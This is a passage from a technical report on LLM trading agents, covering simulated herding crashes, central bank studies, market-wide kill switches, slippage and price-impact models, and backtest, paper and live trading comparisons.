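| Main setting | 93% | 100% | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Decisions every 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 9.2% | 35.9% |
| A different cycle for each agent | 0% | 13% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Half as many value traders | 100% | 100% | 18.4% | 31.6% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Liquidity doesn't thin | 0% | 100% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| Agents split among the three models | 92% | 100% | 9.2% | 12.8% |

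The runs with different cycles are the most relevant to real markets, where agents have no reason to share a 240-second schedule. When each agent had its own cycle of between 60 and 600 seconds, the market crashed in 13% of headline runs with 400 agents and in 97% of runs with 600. Spreading out the orders means it takes more agents to cause a crash, but it doesn't remove the danger.

Splitting each sale into smaller orders works similarly. When each of 200 agents sold in four parts over one cycle, none of the headline runs crashed, compared with about 90% when each agent sold in one order. With 400 agents, all runs crashed either way. Faster agents make things worse because they sell while the price is still falling, before the value traders have caught up.

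The number of agents needed to crash the market also depends on how easily it absorbs sales. In markets two, five and ten times deeper, with 600, 1,500 and 3,000 agents instead of 300, at least 96% of headline runs still crashed. Wang and Saxena note that 1,500 is about 1% of the accounts with agents that Robinhood reported. But those accounts would all have to hold the same stock and react alike, and the base market is about as deep as the market for a thinly traded stock.

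Mixing models gave little protection against the headline because all three models sell on it. Giving the agents different personalities, such as a cautious retiree or a momentum trader, who buys rising stocks and sells falling ones, reduced headline crashes to 4% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents, but every run with 400 still crashed. Among 400 Luna agents, the momentum traders sold as prices fell, so the smaller outside sale caused a crash in every run. It had caused none before the agents were given personalities.

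The value traders are the weakest part of the model. They know the true value exactly, never run out of money and always buy at the same rate. Real buyers might cancel their bids when the price falls quickly, or buy more because the stock is cheap. Halving the number of value traders doubles the fall from the larger sale even without agents, so a percentage such as 17.3% depends as much on the assumed buyers as on DeepSeek.

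The results are also uncertain because each percentage is based on only nine LLM answers. When Wang and Saxena repeatedly resampled those answers, the 17.3% fall ranged only from 15.8% to 18.1%, but the share of runs in which 300 DeepSeek agents turned the smaller sale into a crash ranged from 40% to 100%.

The comparisons between controls are more reliable than any of these numbers. In all 15 settings tested, 400 agents deepened the larger fall by at least 3.5 percentage points. With the freeze and halting loss limits, every fall stayed within 1.1 points of the fall without agents. An operator can learn from this that agents which sell whole positions at about the same time need a stop that works without the LLM and doesn't itself trigger a wave of sales. The results can't be used to predict how many agents would crash a particular stock.

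### Simulations by central banks

The European Central Bank's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Leonello and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a simpler simulation with no stock exchange, in which software investors decide whether to keep their money in a fund or redeem it. If the economy is strong enough, the fund survives even if everybody redeems. If the economy is weak enough, the fund fails whatever they do. In between, the fund survives only if enough investors stay, so each investor's best choice depends on what the others do.

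Some of the investors used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and updates its estimate of how well each one pays. These investors all redeemed, even when the economy was strong. Suppose that staying pays $2 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, while redeeming always pays $1. Staying is worth $1.80 on average. If the program moves its estimate halfway towards each new result, a single failure of the fund lowers the estimate from $1.80 to $0.90, so the program redeems from then on. Unless it occasionally stays as an experiment, it never sees the payments that would correct the mistake. (The numbers are made up, but the study attributes the excessive redemptions to this effect.)

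LLM investors never redeemed when the economy was strong. In the middle range, they had no clear reason to prefer one choice, and their behavior was unpredictable because identical models with identical instructions formed different expectations about what the others would do. Wang and Saxena's agents acted almost in unison because a headline about an accounting investigation gives every model the same reason to sell. LLM agents may therefore act alike in one test and very differently from one another in another test, so a tester needs to include both clear and ambiguous situations.

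Anand and colleagues also gave each LLM its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy, and the models then tended to make the same choice. The ECB bulletin presents this as a possible remedy for unpredictability. But investors that choose alike will presumably also leave together when the economic news is bad enough. The Q-learning investors did not respond to the extra information.

The Bank of England is working on a simulation closer to a real market. In April, Bruce (2026) reported in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* that the bank had told Parliament its tests would focus on herding that could amplify selloffs. In June, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced a project it is running with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will compare LLM portfolio managers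 with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more similar or more different. The project is also meant to test how agents amplify stress and whether interventions change their behavior. As of late August 2026, it was ongoing and its page listed no results.

### A kill switch for the whole market

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked in *Agents of change* (2026) whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She raised this as a question for research and didn't propose a particular rule. She also noted that trading firms currently use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. The ECB bulletin also suggests that circuit breakers may help, but it doesn't test one.

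The simulations with 400 agents suggest two problems with such a switch. A trigger that compares the price with its recent average can miss a fall spread over several minutes, as the exchange pause did. A switch that stops everyone also stops the people who would buy at the lower price. The agents' own freeze avoided the second problem by blocking only the agents, but an exchange could do the same only if it knew which orders came from agents.

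A more sensitive trigger would catch slower falls but would also cause more false halts. If those halts applied to the whole market, they would affect people who don't use agents. The trigger might also attract attackers, because if a small price movement can freeze every agent for ten minutes, a trader could cause that movement deliberately and trade while the agents can't respond.

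## How simulators model slippage, latency and liquidity

In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, the depth of a crash depended heavily on two invented quantities, the price change per share sold and the number of value traders. Every trading simulator needs assumptions like these to decide whether, when and at what price an order fills. An operator who tests a loss limit in simulation also relies on them.

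### Five ways to fill the same order

The first section compared order book replay with a simple backtest, which fills the whole order at the last price or the mid price. Some rules fall between these two, and either subtract a fixed percentage as a trading cost or sell at the best bid and subtract the fee. If the market reacts, the remaining bids can also change during the sale.

The table applies each rule to the emergency sale from the first section, in which the account sells 1,000 shares bought at $100. The best bid is $97.00 when the sale starts. The last row assumes that the agent sends five orders for 200 shares each, and that buyers lower their remaining bids by 50 cents after the first order.

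| Fill rule | Average price | Loss | What it leaves out |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Mid price | $97.05 | 2.95% | Spread, fees, depth, reactions |
| Mid price less 0.1% | $96.95 | 3.05% | Any effect of order size or market conditions on the cost |
| Best bid less a 0.01% fee | $96.99 | 3.01% | The lower bids that a large order reaches |
| Order book replay | $96.26 | 3.74% | Reactions to the sale |
| Reacting market | $95.86 | 4.14% | Any behavior the programmer didn't think of |

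The fixed percentage is the same for 10 shares as for 10,000, and the same on a quiet afternoon as in a crash. So although it looks cautious here because it exceeds the fee and half the spread, a percentage that is right on average can be far too low on the days when a loss limit triggers.

Many simulators have no order book at all, only price bars, which give the opening, highest, lowest and closing price and the volume for each period. They estimate slippage with a formula instead. In *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, Xue (2026) uses one that, for a sale, comes to

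$$p_{\text{sale}} = p_{\text{close}}\left(1 - \left[\frac{\text{spread}}{2} + s_0 + \kappa\frac{q}{V} + \lambda v\right]\right)$$

where $s_0$ is a basic slippage of 0.02%, $q$ the number of shares sold, $V$ the bar's volume and $v$ the bar's price range as a fraction of its closing price. The constants $\kappa$ and $\lambda$ determine how much order size and volatility matter. In the default setting, $\kappa$ is 0.15 and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Selling 350 shares in a bar of a million adds about 0.005% for size, while a price range of 1% adds 0.1%. For a small account, the size term therefore hardly matters.

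Xue's simulator also caps each order at a percentage of the bar's volume and cancels the rest. With a 1% cap and a bar of 20,000 shares, an emergency sale of 1,000 shares would sell only 200. The operator then has to check whether the loss limit sends another order for the remaining 800, a problem that never arises in a simulator that fills every order completely. The simulator models latency by moving the order to a later bar, so with one-hour bars it can't represent a four-minute delay.

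### Limit orders and queues

An agent can avoid slippage by selling with a limit order, but the order might not fill. To simulate whether it fills, a program must track how many shares are ahead of it in the queue. *Market Simulation under Adverse Selection* (2024) describes how the simulator from Trading Technologies, a professional trading platform, gives each order an imaginary queue position and fills it once enough real volume has traded. If 500 shares are ahead of an agent's order for 100, the order fills completely after 600 shares have traded at that price. For small orders, the results can often match real trading. Simpler programs put every order at the front of the queue, where it fills when the next market order arrives.

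Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025), in *To Make, or to Take, That Is the Question*, measured fills with real orders. In one week, they placed 232,897 minimum-size limit orders for a Bitcoin contract on the crypto exchange Binance, without using a trading signal to time them. They left each order at the best price until it filled or the price moved away. When the queues to buy and sell were about equal, half of these orders filled. An earlier study had estimated from other traders' orders that less than 2% would fill in the same situation. Those traders chose when to place and cancel their orders, so an agent can't use their fill rate to predict how often its own orders would fill.

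Matching the average fill rate isn't enough either. A buy order always fills if the price falls through it, but may not fill if the price rises first. Suppose an agent places 100 buy orders, and the price then falls one tick after 50 of them and rises one tick after the other 50. In the worst case, only the 50 orders placed before a fall are filled, so every purchase immediately loses a tick. A simulator that fills a random half of the orders would have the correct fill rate but an average loss of zero.

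*The Negative Drift of a Limit Order Fill* (2024) proposes backtest rules that account for this effect. However, it adjusts them to match fills in the Trading Technologies simulator, so any error in that simulator carries over to the backtest. A comparison with real orders, such as those on Binance, would be stronger evidence.

### Why replay can't show buyers leaving

*Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* points out that replay is exact as long as the agent does nothing. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) adds that replay becomes less realistic the more the agent trades. If the agent sells 1,000 shares, a real buyer may suspect bad news and cancel a bid, but the recorded buyer cancels only if the recording contains a cancellation at that moment.

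Replaying a recorded crash doesn't show how buyers would react to the agent's own sales. The buyers in the recording left because of other people's sales, so they leave at the same times even if the agent sells twice as much.

Balch and colleagues compared how the price responds to a large order in a replay of recorded data and in a simulated market whose traders react. In replay, they placed 100 buy orders and 100 sell orders, each in its own run and for twice the quantity available at the best price. The price jumped and then moved back towards its recorded path, which it reached after the sales but not reliably after the purchases. For the reacting market, they used *ABIDES* with 100 background traders and ran every simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with the large order and once without. The price settled at a new level after the order. The background traders now owned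 different numbers of shares and valued additional shares differently, and some also adjusted to the new best prices.

The two experiments used different order sizes and markets, so they don't measure the effect of the reactions. Balch and colleagues say the lasting change agrees better with existing models of market impact, but nobody can observe what a real market would have done without the order.

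Replay remains common because it uses real historical orders. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) uses this method and states that its replay doesn't model how other traders adjust their quotes.

A simulator can instead generate new orders from statistics of real ones. In *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026) measure how often each kind of order followed a given spread and imbalance between the best bid and ask, then draw the next order from those frequencies. When the agent changes the book, the probabilities change too. The model also includes a feedback rule in which past trades influence later ones, so that the price partly recovers after a large order.

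Noble and colleagues' simulator works for ordinary trading in stocks such as Pfizer and Intel, but it is less suitable for an emergency sale. Each trade can use only the orders at the best price, and any unfilled part waits there as a limit order. They chose this rule because trades through several price levels are rare in their data. When a price level empties, the simulator draws the newly visible depth from its usual distribution, but in a crash that depth may have disappeared too.

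### Temporary and permanent impact

If selling everything at once is expensive, the agent can sell gradually, but the price may fall further in the meantime. Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss published the best-known model of this trade-off around 2000. It divides the sale into intervals of length $\tau$, with $n_k$ shares sold in interval $k$:

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + \sigma\sqrt{\tau}\,\xi_k - \gamma n_k$$

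$$\tilde S_k = S_{k-1} - \eta\frac{n_k}{\tau}$$

$S_k$ is the market price after the interval, and $\tilde S_k$ is the price the seller gets during it. The first equation contains a random price change, with volatility $\sigma$ and a standard normal draw $\xi_k$. It also contains the permanent impact $\gamma n_k$, which lowers the price for all later sales. The second equation contains the temporary impact, which depends on the speed of selling, $n_k/\tau$, and disappears afterwards.

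Suppose the temporary impact is 0.05 cents for each share per minute, and the price typically moves 10 cents in a minute. Selling 1,000 shares in one minute costs 50 cents a share, or $500. Selling 100 shares a minute for ten minutes costs 5 cents a share, or $50, but price changes during the sale add a gain or loss with a standard deviation of about $169. If permanent impact is 0.01 cents per share sold, it adds $45 to the cost of the slower sale.

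In the model, the seller chooses the schedule that minimizes the expected cost plus a multiple of its variance. The more the seller dislikes risk, the more they sell at the start. A stop-loss that sends a single market order is the extreme case, in which the seller accepts any cost to avoid waiting.

In the basic model, $\sigma$, $\gamma$ and $\eta$ stay constant during the sale. In a crash they can all rise, possibly because of the sale itself. If the temporary impact became five times as large, the one-minute sale would cost $2,500. A schedule based on calm-market values wouldn't allow for this.

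### The square-root rule

Another widely used estimate needs only the size of the order and two facts about the day's trading. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) gives it as

$$I = Y\sigma_D\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V_D}}$$

where $I$ is the average price change between the start and end of an order for $Q$ shares, as a fraction of the price. The stock's volatility that day is $\sigma_D$, its trading volume is $V_D$, and $Y$ is a constant of around 1. An order four times as large moves the price only twice as far.

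A proportional rule can therefore underestimate the impact of small orders and overestimate the impact of large ones. Suppose daily volatility is 2% and a tester sets a proportional rule to match the square-root rule with $Y = 1$ for orders of 1% of daily volume, where the impact is 0.2%. For an order of 0.1% of volume, the proportional rule gives 0.02% instead of 0.06%, and for an order of 4% it gives 0.8% instead of 0.4%. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) attributes the square-root relationship to unusually low liquidity near the current price, which lets even a small order move the price noticeably.

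The evidence for the rule is fairly strong for ordinary trading. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024) used the records of every trading account for all liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years and found support for the same exponent throughout.

*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) tested the law on Apple stock. The data didn't include traders' identities, so Vasaikar grouped trades that mostly went in the same direction and treated each group as one order. For 1,012 such orders, $Y$ was 0.69, or about 0.34 after a correction for mixing different traders' orders. When he estimated the exponent from the data, he got 0.50, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.66. This rules out impact proportional to order size, but the study covers only one stock, and its main fit uses just four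 points, each the average impact for a range of order sizes.

Under the square-root rule, the impact of a sale doesn't depend on how long it takes, while in the Almgren–Chriss model the temporary impact shrinks as the seller slows down. *Market Impact in a Latent Order Book* (2018) notes that the way an order is executed affects its impact in real data, but describes the square-root rule as a good first approximation. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) limits the rule to orders that are a small part of the volume and are executed neither very quickly nor very slowly. A stop-loss that empties several price levels at once falls outside this range, so the current order book is a better guide to its impact.

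### A 3% limit in calm and stressed markets

A delay exposes the account to price movements before the order arrives. If the delay is $t$ and the trading session lasts $T$, one standard deviation of this price drift is

$$\sigma_D\sqrt{\frac{t}{T}}$$

This rule also contains a square root, but *Order flow and price formation* (2021) stresses that the two rules are unrelated. Impact moves the price against the seller on average, while drift can help or hurt the seller.

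Suppose an LLM takes 240 seconds to respond after the $100,000 account reaches its 3% limit. The session lasts 6.5 hours, or 23,400 seconds, and the order is normally 1% of the daily volume. In the stressed case, volatility is four times as high and volume falls to a quarter of its normal level, so the same order is 4% of the daily volume. The table uses $Y = 1$ and treats the whole impact as a cost.

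| | Calm | Stressed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Daily volatility | 2% | 8% |
| Order as a share of daily volume | 1% | 4% |
| Impact | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| One standard deviation of drift | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Final loss with impact only | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| Final loss with impact and adverse drift | 3.4% | 5.3% |

The limit triggers at 3% in both columns. If the drift is normally distributed, it will be worse than the assumed 0.8% in about one in six stressed sales.

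This calculation is rough. Some of the shares sell before the price impact reaches its full size, so the average cost might be closer to two-thirds of the full impact, which would reduce the 4.6% loss to 4.0%. With Vasaikar's two values of $Y$ for Apple, the loss would be 3.5% to 4.1%. Trading volume also often rises on volatile days instead of falling. If volume were unchanged, the stressed impact would be 0.8% and the loss before drift about 3.8%. All of these losses are above the limit.

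If code enforces the limit with a one-second delay, the stressed drift shrinks from 0.8% to 0.05%, but the impact stays the same. In a very liquid stock that trades 50 million shares a day, selling 1,000 shares has an estimated impact of less than 0.01% in calm conditions, so the 240-second delay is by far the larger problem.

Holding less stock is a more practical way to reduce the loss than making the limit trigger earlier. If the account held only 500 shares and kept the rest in cash, the loss in the last row would fall from 5.3% to 3.9%. To end at 3% in the stressed case with impact and adverse drift, the limit would have to trigger at a loss of 0.6%. With 8% daily volatility, a price change of that size is normal within about two minutes, so the agent would hardly be able to trade.

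### Why volatility, delay and thin books arrive together

In a crash, high volatility, slow responses and thin order books have common causes and make each other worse, but a tester might simulate them separately. If the three were independent and each occurred on one day in 100, they would all coincide on only one day in a million.

A trader who leaves a buy order in the book risks having it filled just before the price drops. This risk grows with volatility, so buyers lower or cancel their bids. The next sale then moves the price further, which increases volatility again. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) describes volatility as directly proportional to the strength of square-root impact, so a simulator that raises only one of them above its calm-market value is probably inconsistent.

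Price changes and cancellations also produce more messages, which can queue in the systems of exchanges, brokers and traders. In Noble and colleagues' data on Pfizer, events followed each other faster when one side of the book was much larger than the other. They cite a finding that races, in which several traders react to the same signal almost at once, occur about once a minute per stock and make up about 20% of trading volume on major exchanges. A delay that hardly matters in a quiet market can cause a seller to lose such a race and sell at the next price. Delays also increase the risk for buyers who can't cancel quickly, which gives them another reason to leave early.

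Other accounts' loss limits may trigger at the same time, as they did in Wang and Saxena's simulation. *Co-impact* (2018) found that the square-root rule applies to the combined size of orders in the same direction. If other accounts sell another 12% of the daily volume in the stressed example, the combined orders total 16% and the impact rises from 1.6% to 3.2%. The account then loses about 6.1% even without drift, although its own order is the same size.

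### Experiments that change the execution rules

Two studies changed how orders fill while keeping the market and the trading methods the same. The first, Xue (2026), *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, introduces the TradeArena simulator. In its main comparison, a rule-based agent traded three artificial assets for 120 periods. The table shows averages over three random seeds.

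| Execution | Return | Largest drawdown | Fill rate | Slippage cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ideal | 48.6% | 1.9% | 96.5% | 271 |
| Realistic | 42.3% | 2.5% | 87.6% | 4,306 |
| Constrained latency | 33.0% | 4.8% | 72.2% | 6,621 |

Slippage costs rose nearly sixteenfold between ideal and realistic execution, but the agent kept most of its return. The drawdowns matter more for a safety test. If an operator set a 3% drawdown limit, the average drawdown would stay within it under the first two settings but exceed it under the third.

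In further tests, low liquidity alone reduced the return from 42.3% to 41.7%, while higher latency reduced it to 27.6%. Latency may not have the larger effect for other accounts, because this depends on how large the agent's trades are compared with the simulated volume.

The same kind of agent earned 96.5% with ideal execution and 13.6% with realistic execution on real S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ether prices from May 2021 to May 2026. The largest drawdown was almost the same, at 36.5% and 36.6%. Simulating ideal execution can therefore greatly exaggerate profits without making drawdowns look smaller. In a separate test on 51 stocks over only 40 trading hours, extra latency turned a 1.4% loss into a 2.0% gain, presumably because the delayed orders happened to fill at better times.

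TradeArena didn't use order book data, and Xue presents its execution settings as stress tests. Its slippage figures show how sensitive the results are to the rules, but an operator can't use them to estimate what a broker's customers would pay.

The second study, whose price formula appears above, compared twelve trading methods under six execution settings. Five methods used signals from LLMs, and seven were simple rules such as buying and holding or allocating money at random. Each method started with $100,000 and two assets and made 12 decisions on the same artificial price paths. The settings ranged from immediate complete fills to a combination of longer delays, a wider spread, smaller permitted orders and stronger impact. The main experiment covered three kinds of market with ten random seeds each, for a total of 2,160 runs.

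Xue ranked the methods by Sharpe ratio and used Kendall's tau to measure how well two rankings agreed. Tau is 1 if every pair of methods is in the same order in both rankings, and 0 if as many pairs are reversed as unchanged. Tau between the rankings under near-ideal and default execution was 0.82 in calm markets and 0.21 in volatile ones. With twelve methods, 0.21 means that 26 of the 66 pairs changed order.

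With near-ideal fills in the volatile markets, the top five methods were all simple rules, and even the random allocator ranked above every LLM method. Under the default setting, four of the top five were LLM methods, and the random allocator ranked tenth. The methods' scores were close together and their uncertainty intervals overlapped, so these rankings don't show that LLMs trade better under realistic conditions. The intervals for the two tau values also overlapped slightly, at 0.00 to 0.52 in volatile markets and 0.48 to 0.94 in calm ones.

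The large change in ranking also depends on the short test. A Sharpe ratio based on 12 returns is very noisy, and moving one trade to the next bar can change it considerably. When Xue ranked by total return instead, tau in volatile markets was 0.70. When eleven of the methods were tested on ten assets instead of two, agreement on the Sharpe ratio rose from 0.24 to 0.85. Testing the seven simple rules on real prices gave values between 0.71 and 0.90.

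An operator comparing agents should rerun all of them under different fill rules. Subtracting an estimated cost from each score afterwards is a poor substitute, because Xue found that an agent's own fill rate and slippage explained less than 2% of the variation in how far it moved in the ranking.

The study contains little evidence about large orders or emergency stops. With $100,000, no order from the rule-based methods came close to the limits on order size. In a repetition with $30 million, those limits affected 33% to 95% of fills, but agreement between the rankings stayed at 0.81. All methods had a kill switch set to trigger at a 20% drawdown, but the rule-based methods never triggered it in 840 steps. So the experiment shows how execution affects rankings, but it didn't test how much an account loses after its kill switch triggers.

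### Checking a simulator against real fills

An operator can check a simulator by sending small real orders and entering the same orders into the simulation. For each order, the log should record the price and time of the decision, of the order's arrival at the exchange, and of each fill or cancellation. Albers and colleagues' method of placing orders without a trading signal helps because the records would otherwise cover only the moments when the agent had a signal to trade.

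The total difference from the decision price has several possible causes, and it helps to separate them. For a sale of $Q$ shares of which $q$ fill,

$$\text{shortfall} = q(P_d-P_a) + q(P_a-\bar P) + (Q-q)(P_d-P_e)$$

where $P_d$ is the price at the decision, $P_a$ the price when the order arrives, $\bar P$ the average price obtained and $P_e$ the price at the end. The three terms are the costs of delay, execution and unsold shares.

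Suppose the agent decides to sell 1,000 shares at $97.00, and the best bid is $96.90 when the order arrives. It sells 800 shares at an average of $96.50, and the price then falls to $95.00. The delay cost $80, execution cost $320 and the 200 unsold shares cost $400. A simulator that assumes complete fills would miss the $400, the largest part of the total. If the operator increased the simulated slippage to compensate, the total might match for this order but would be wrong for others.

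The operator should set the simulator's parameters using some of the records and check its predictions against the rest. The check should cover extreme cases as well as averages, because a loss limit is most likely to trigger under unusual conditions. For example, if the simulator gives a slippage that only 5% of orders should exceed, about ten of 200 real orders should exceed it. If 30 do, the simulator understates how often high slippage occurs, even if its average is correct. The parameters also need regular updates. Vasaikar re-estimated the uncorrected $Y$ for Apple every week for 32 weeks, and the estimates ranged from 0.63 to 1.01.

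Reacting simulators need a further check because they generate a whole market. Noble and colleagues simulated 1,000 trading hours and compared the mix of orders, the level of activity, volatility and returns with real data. A realistic simulator must match these statistics, but matching them doesn't establish that the simulated traders would react correctly to an emergency sale. Their data also exclude the first and last half hour of each trading day, so an operator whose agent trades at the open would need separate data.

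Small test orders can't show how much a large one would move the price. Suppose orders of 0.1% of daily volume have an average impact of 0.05%, and the operator wants to know the impact of an order 40 times as large. The square-root rule gives about 0.3% and a proportional rule gives 2%, although both match the average for the small orders. Similarly, Nandi and colleagues' two models of how prices react agreed for small displayed orders but not for large ones. Placing the large order would provide only one real data point, and the operator would incur the cost they were trying to avoid.

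Crashes are also rare, so they provide few fills, and the next one may involve different traders or thousands of similar agents. The operator can still rerun the loss-limit test with both impact rules, several delays and bids that disappear during the sale. If the loss is unacceptable under any plausible combination, the position is too large for a 3% limit, even if the simulator matches every small order in the log.

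## Trading agents followed from simulation into real markets

An operator can measure the sim-to-real gap by running the same agent in simulation and with real money during the same weeks. *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this on the cryptocurrency exchange OKX, starting with 32 trading methods. Twenty-four used machine learning to predict the returns of ten cryptocurrencies and bought those predicted to do best. Two used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its trades earn. Three relied directly on an LLM, and three were what the study calls trading agents, which add parts such as a memory of past decisions to an LLM.

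Yu and colleagues trained and tuned the methods on prices from 2021 to 2024, then backtested all 32 on prices from 2025. They ran 14 of them in paper trading from 4 June to 21 September 2026, and four of those with real money from 24 August to 21 September. They describe five live methods in their plan but report results for four. The exchange hosted the test environment for paper trading, where the methods sent orders as they would in live trading and received simulated fills.

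### A new period changed more than new fills

In the 2025 backtest, 23 of the 24 machine learning methods made money and none of the other eight did. In paper trading, only two of the eight machine learning methods selected made money, while all six of the other methods did. The reversal could have come from unrealistic fills in the backtest or from a change in the market, since Bitcoin lost 7.6% in 2025 and gained 30.4% during the paper trading. To separate these explanations, Yu and colleagues also backtested the 14 methods on the paper-trading period. The table shows the returns of some of them. The first five use machine learning, and FinMem is a trading agent.

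| Method | Backtest, 2025 | Backtest, June–September 2026 | Paper trading, June–September 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GATs | 71.7% | −15.9% | −8.8% |
| TCN | 62.9% | −35.2% | −33.2% |
| XGBoost | 41.9% | 34.0% | 27.5% |
| LSTM | 32.9% | 24.1% | 34.1% |
| MLP | 30.3% | −45.6% | −46.8% |
| FinMem | −20.8% | −6.6% | 5.3% |

For the eight machine learning methods, returns differed by an average of 57 percentage points between the 2025 backtest and the summer 2026 backtest, and by an average of 5 points between the summer backtest and paper trading. The 2025 backtest covered a full year and the summer one only three and a half months, but the shorter period alone doesn't explain why TCN went from a large gain to a large loss. Selection probably contributed, since Yu and colleagues advanced methods that had done well in 2025.

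Ten of the 14 methods earned more in paper trading than in the matching backtest. This is weak evidence that backtests are generally too pessimistic, since at least ten methods would do better about 9% of the time if each had an even chance of doing better or worse. The evidence is weaker still because all 14 methods traded in the same market.

The gaps for individual methods were large enough to affect a safety test. The method using the LLM DeepSeek had a largest drawdown of 3.3% in the summer backtest and 8.8% in paper trading. An operator with a 5% drawdown limit would have seen no breach in the backtest but at least one in paper trading. For the trading agent FinAgent, the largest drawdown fell from 15.3% in the backtest to 7.9% in paper trading.

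Yu and colleagues intended to keep each method's settings fixed between stages, but they changed them for DeepSeek and Qwen, two methods named after their LLMs. In the 2025 backtest, both traded only Bitcoin, with tenfold leverage. Each position was worth ten times the money behind it, so a 10% fall in its value would wipe out the whole stake. In paper trading, they used twofold leverage, and the code capped positions at 15% of the account per coin and 60% in total. DeepSeek's largest drawdown fell from 97% to 9%, and Qwen's from 83% to 12%. The caps and lower leverage must have helped, but the market was also different.

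The prompt for these two methods also contained a loss limit. It required a stop-loss price for every trade and an expected loss of no more than 3% of the account at that price. The program recorded the stops but never sent them to the exchange. The study therefore contains no test of the 3% limit, although a reader who saw only the prompt might assume that it does. (The cap on each coin gives some protection. With 15% of the account in one coin, that coin has to fall by 20% to cost the account 3%.)

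### Delays and prices

In paper trading, Yu and colleagues measured the delay between each decision and its execution, and the difference between the intended and obtained prices. The delay averaged 19 seconds for machine learning methods, 187 seconds for LLM methods and 523 seconds for trading agents. The study reports average price differences of 0.36%, 1.48% and 1.79%, respectively.

These percentages are probably ten times too high. Yu and colleagues label the same measure as per thousand in their live results, and they print other per-thousand figures with a percent sign in their text. Bitcoin's volatility also supports the smaller figures. During the paper trading it was about 42% a year, which implies a typical movement of 0.10% in 187 seconds and 0.17% in 523 seconds. Differences of 0.148% and 0.179% would fit this fairly well, but an average of 1.48% after three minutes would be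 extraordinary. On an emergency sale of $97,000, a difference of 0.148% is about $144, and 1.48% is about $1,436.

Across the 14 methods, delay had almost no correlation (0.05) with the size of the gap between backtest and paper trading returns. Fourteen methods are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but delay and price can't be the whole explanation. Qwen had the smallest price difference of any method and the largest gap, with a return of 11.4% in the backtest and 37.8% in paper trading.

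Some of that gap may be due to the LLM choosing different trades. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same recorded market situations three times each and didn't let them stay out of the market. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen 3.7 models did so in about 90% to 95%. Small differences in timing also matter. In each of three pairs of identical setups whose schedules differed by 15 minutes, one setup ended up and the other ended down (+$21 and −$88, +$17 and −$38, and +$9 and −$75).

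An operator can measure this variation by running two paper accounts with identical settings alongside the live account. If the two paper accounts end 5 points apart, a 5-point gap between paper and live trading doesn't show that the simulator is wrong. Yu and colleagues compare only one paper result with one live result for each method, so the gaps they report include both execution effects and luck.

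### Four weeks with real money

The table shows the four live methods over the same four weeks in all three settings. TRA is another machine learning method.

| Method | Return: backtest | Return: paper | Return: live | Largest drawdown: backtest | Largest drawdown: paper | Largest drawdown: live |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LSTM | −2.3% | −0.5% | −0.3% | 8.1% | 9.3% | 7.7% |
| TRA | −9.2% | −10.8% | −14.7% | 18.4% | 19.1% | 21.5% |
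| XGBoost | −3.6% | 0.3% | −0.8% | 10.2% | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| Qwen | 6.2% | 10.1% | 3.7% | 4.9% | 7.3% | 6.1% |

Only Qwen made money, and all four methods did worse than holding Bitcoin, which gained 11.6%. Paper trading predicted live returns slightly better than backtesting did, with an average error of 2.9 percentage points instead of 3.2, though Qwen's backtest was closer to its live return than its paper account was. Four methods are hardly enough to rank the two kinds of test. TRA's drawdowns matter more for setting a drawdown limit, because TRA would have stayed within a 20% limit in the backtest and in paper trading but breached it with real money.

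Most of the drop in returns after the methods went live also occurred in their paper accounts, so live execution wasn't the main cause. Yu and colleagues chose the methods with the highest paper-trading alpha, a measure of return beyond what a method's exposure to Bitcoin would explain. Before the live stage, the paper accounts of LSTM, XGBoost, Qwen and TRA had gained roughly 35%, 27%, 25% and 9% (calculated by dividing growth over the whole paper period by growth during the live weeks). Over the next four weeks, the same paper accounts lost an average of 0.2%, while the live accounts lost an average of 3.0%. One would expect returns to drop on paper too when methods are selected partly for their luck.

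Execution got worse with real money. Average slippage, the difference between intended and obtained prices, was six times as large as in paper trading, rising from about 0.03% to 0.19% if the reported figures are read as parts per thousand. On a $97,000 sale, that would increase the loss from $30 to $180 if prices always moved against the seller. Average delay rose only from 39 to 47 seconds. The paper-trading figures cover the whole summer and the live figures only four weeks, but Bitcoin was about equally volatile in both periods, so volatility probably didn't cause the increase in slippage. The exchange's test environment is therefore a poor place to measure slippage, even though it uses the exchange's own software.

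Four weeks is too short to judge the strategies. Qwen's live returns had a volatility of 32% a year, or about 9% over four weeks, so its 3.7% gain could easily be due to chance. The live orders were also small, so the test can't measure how much a large trader would move the market.

### 1,544 accounts buy the same token

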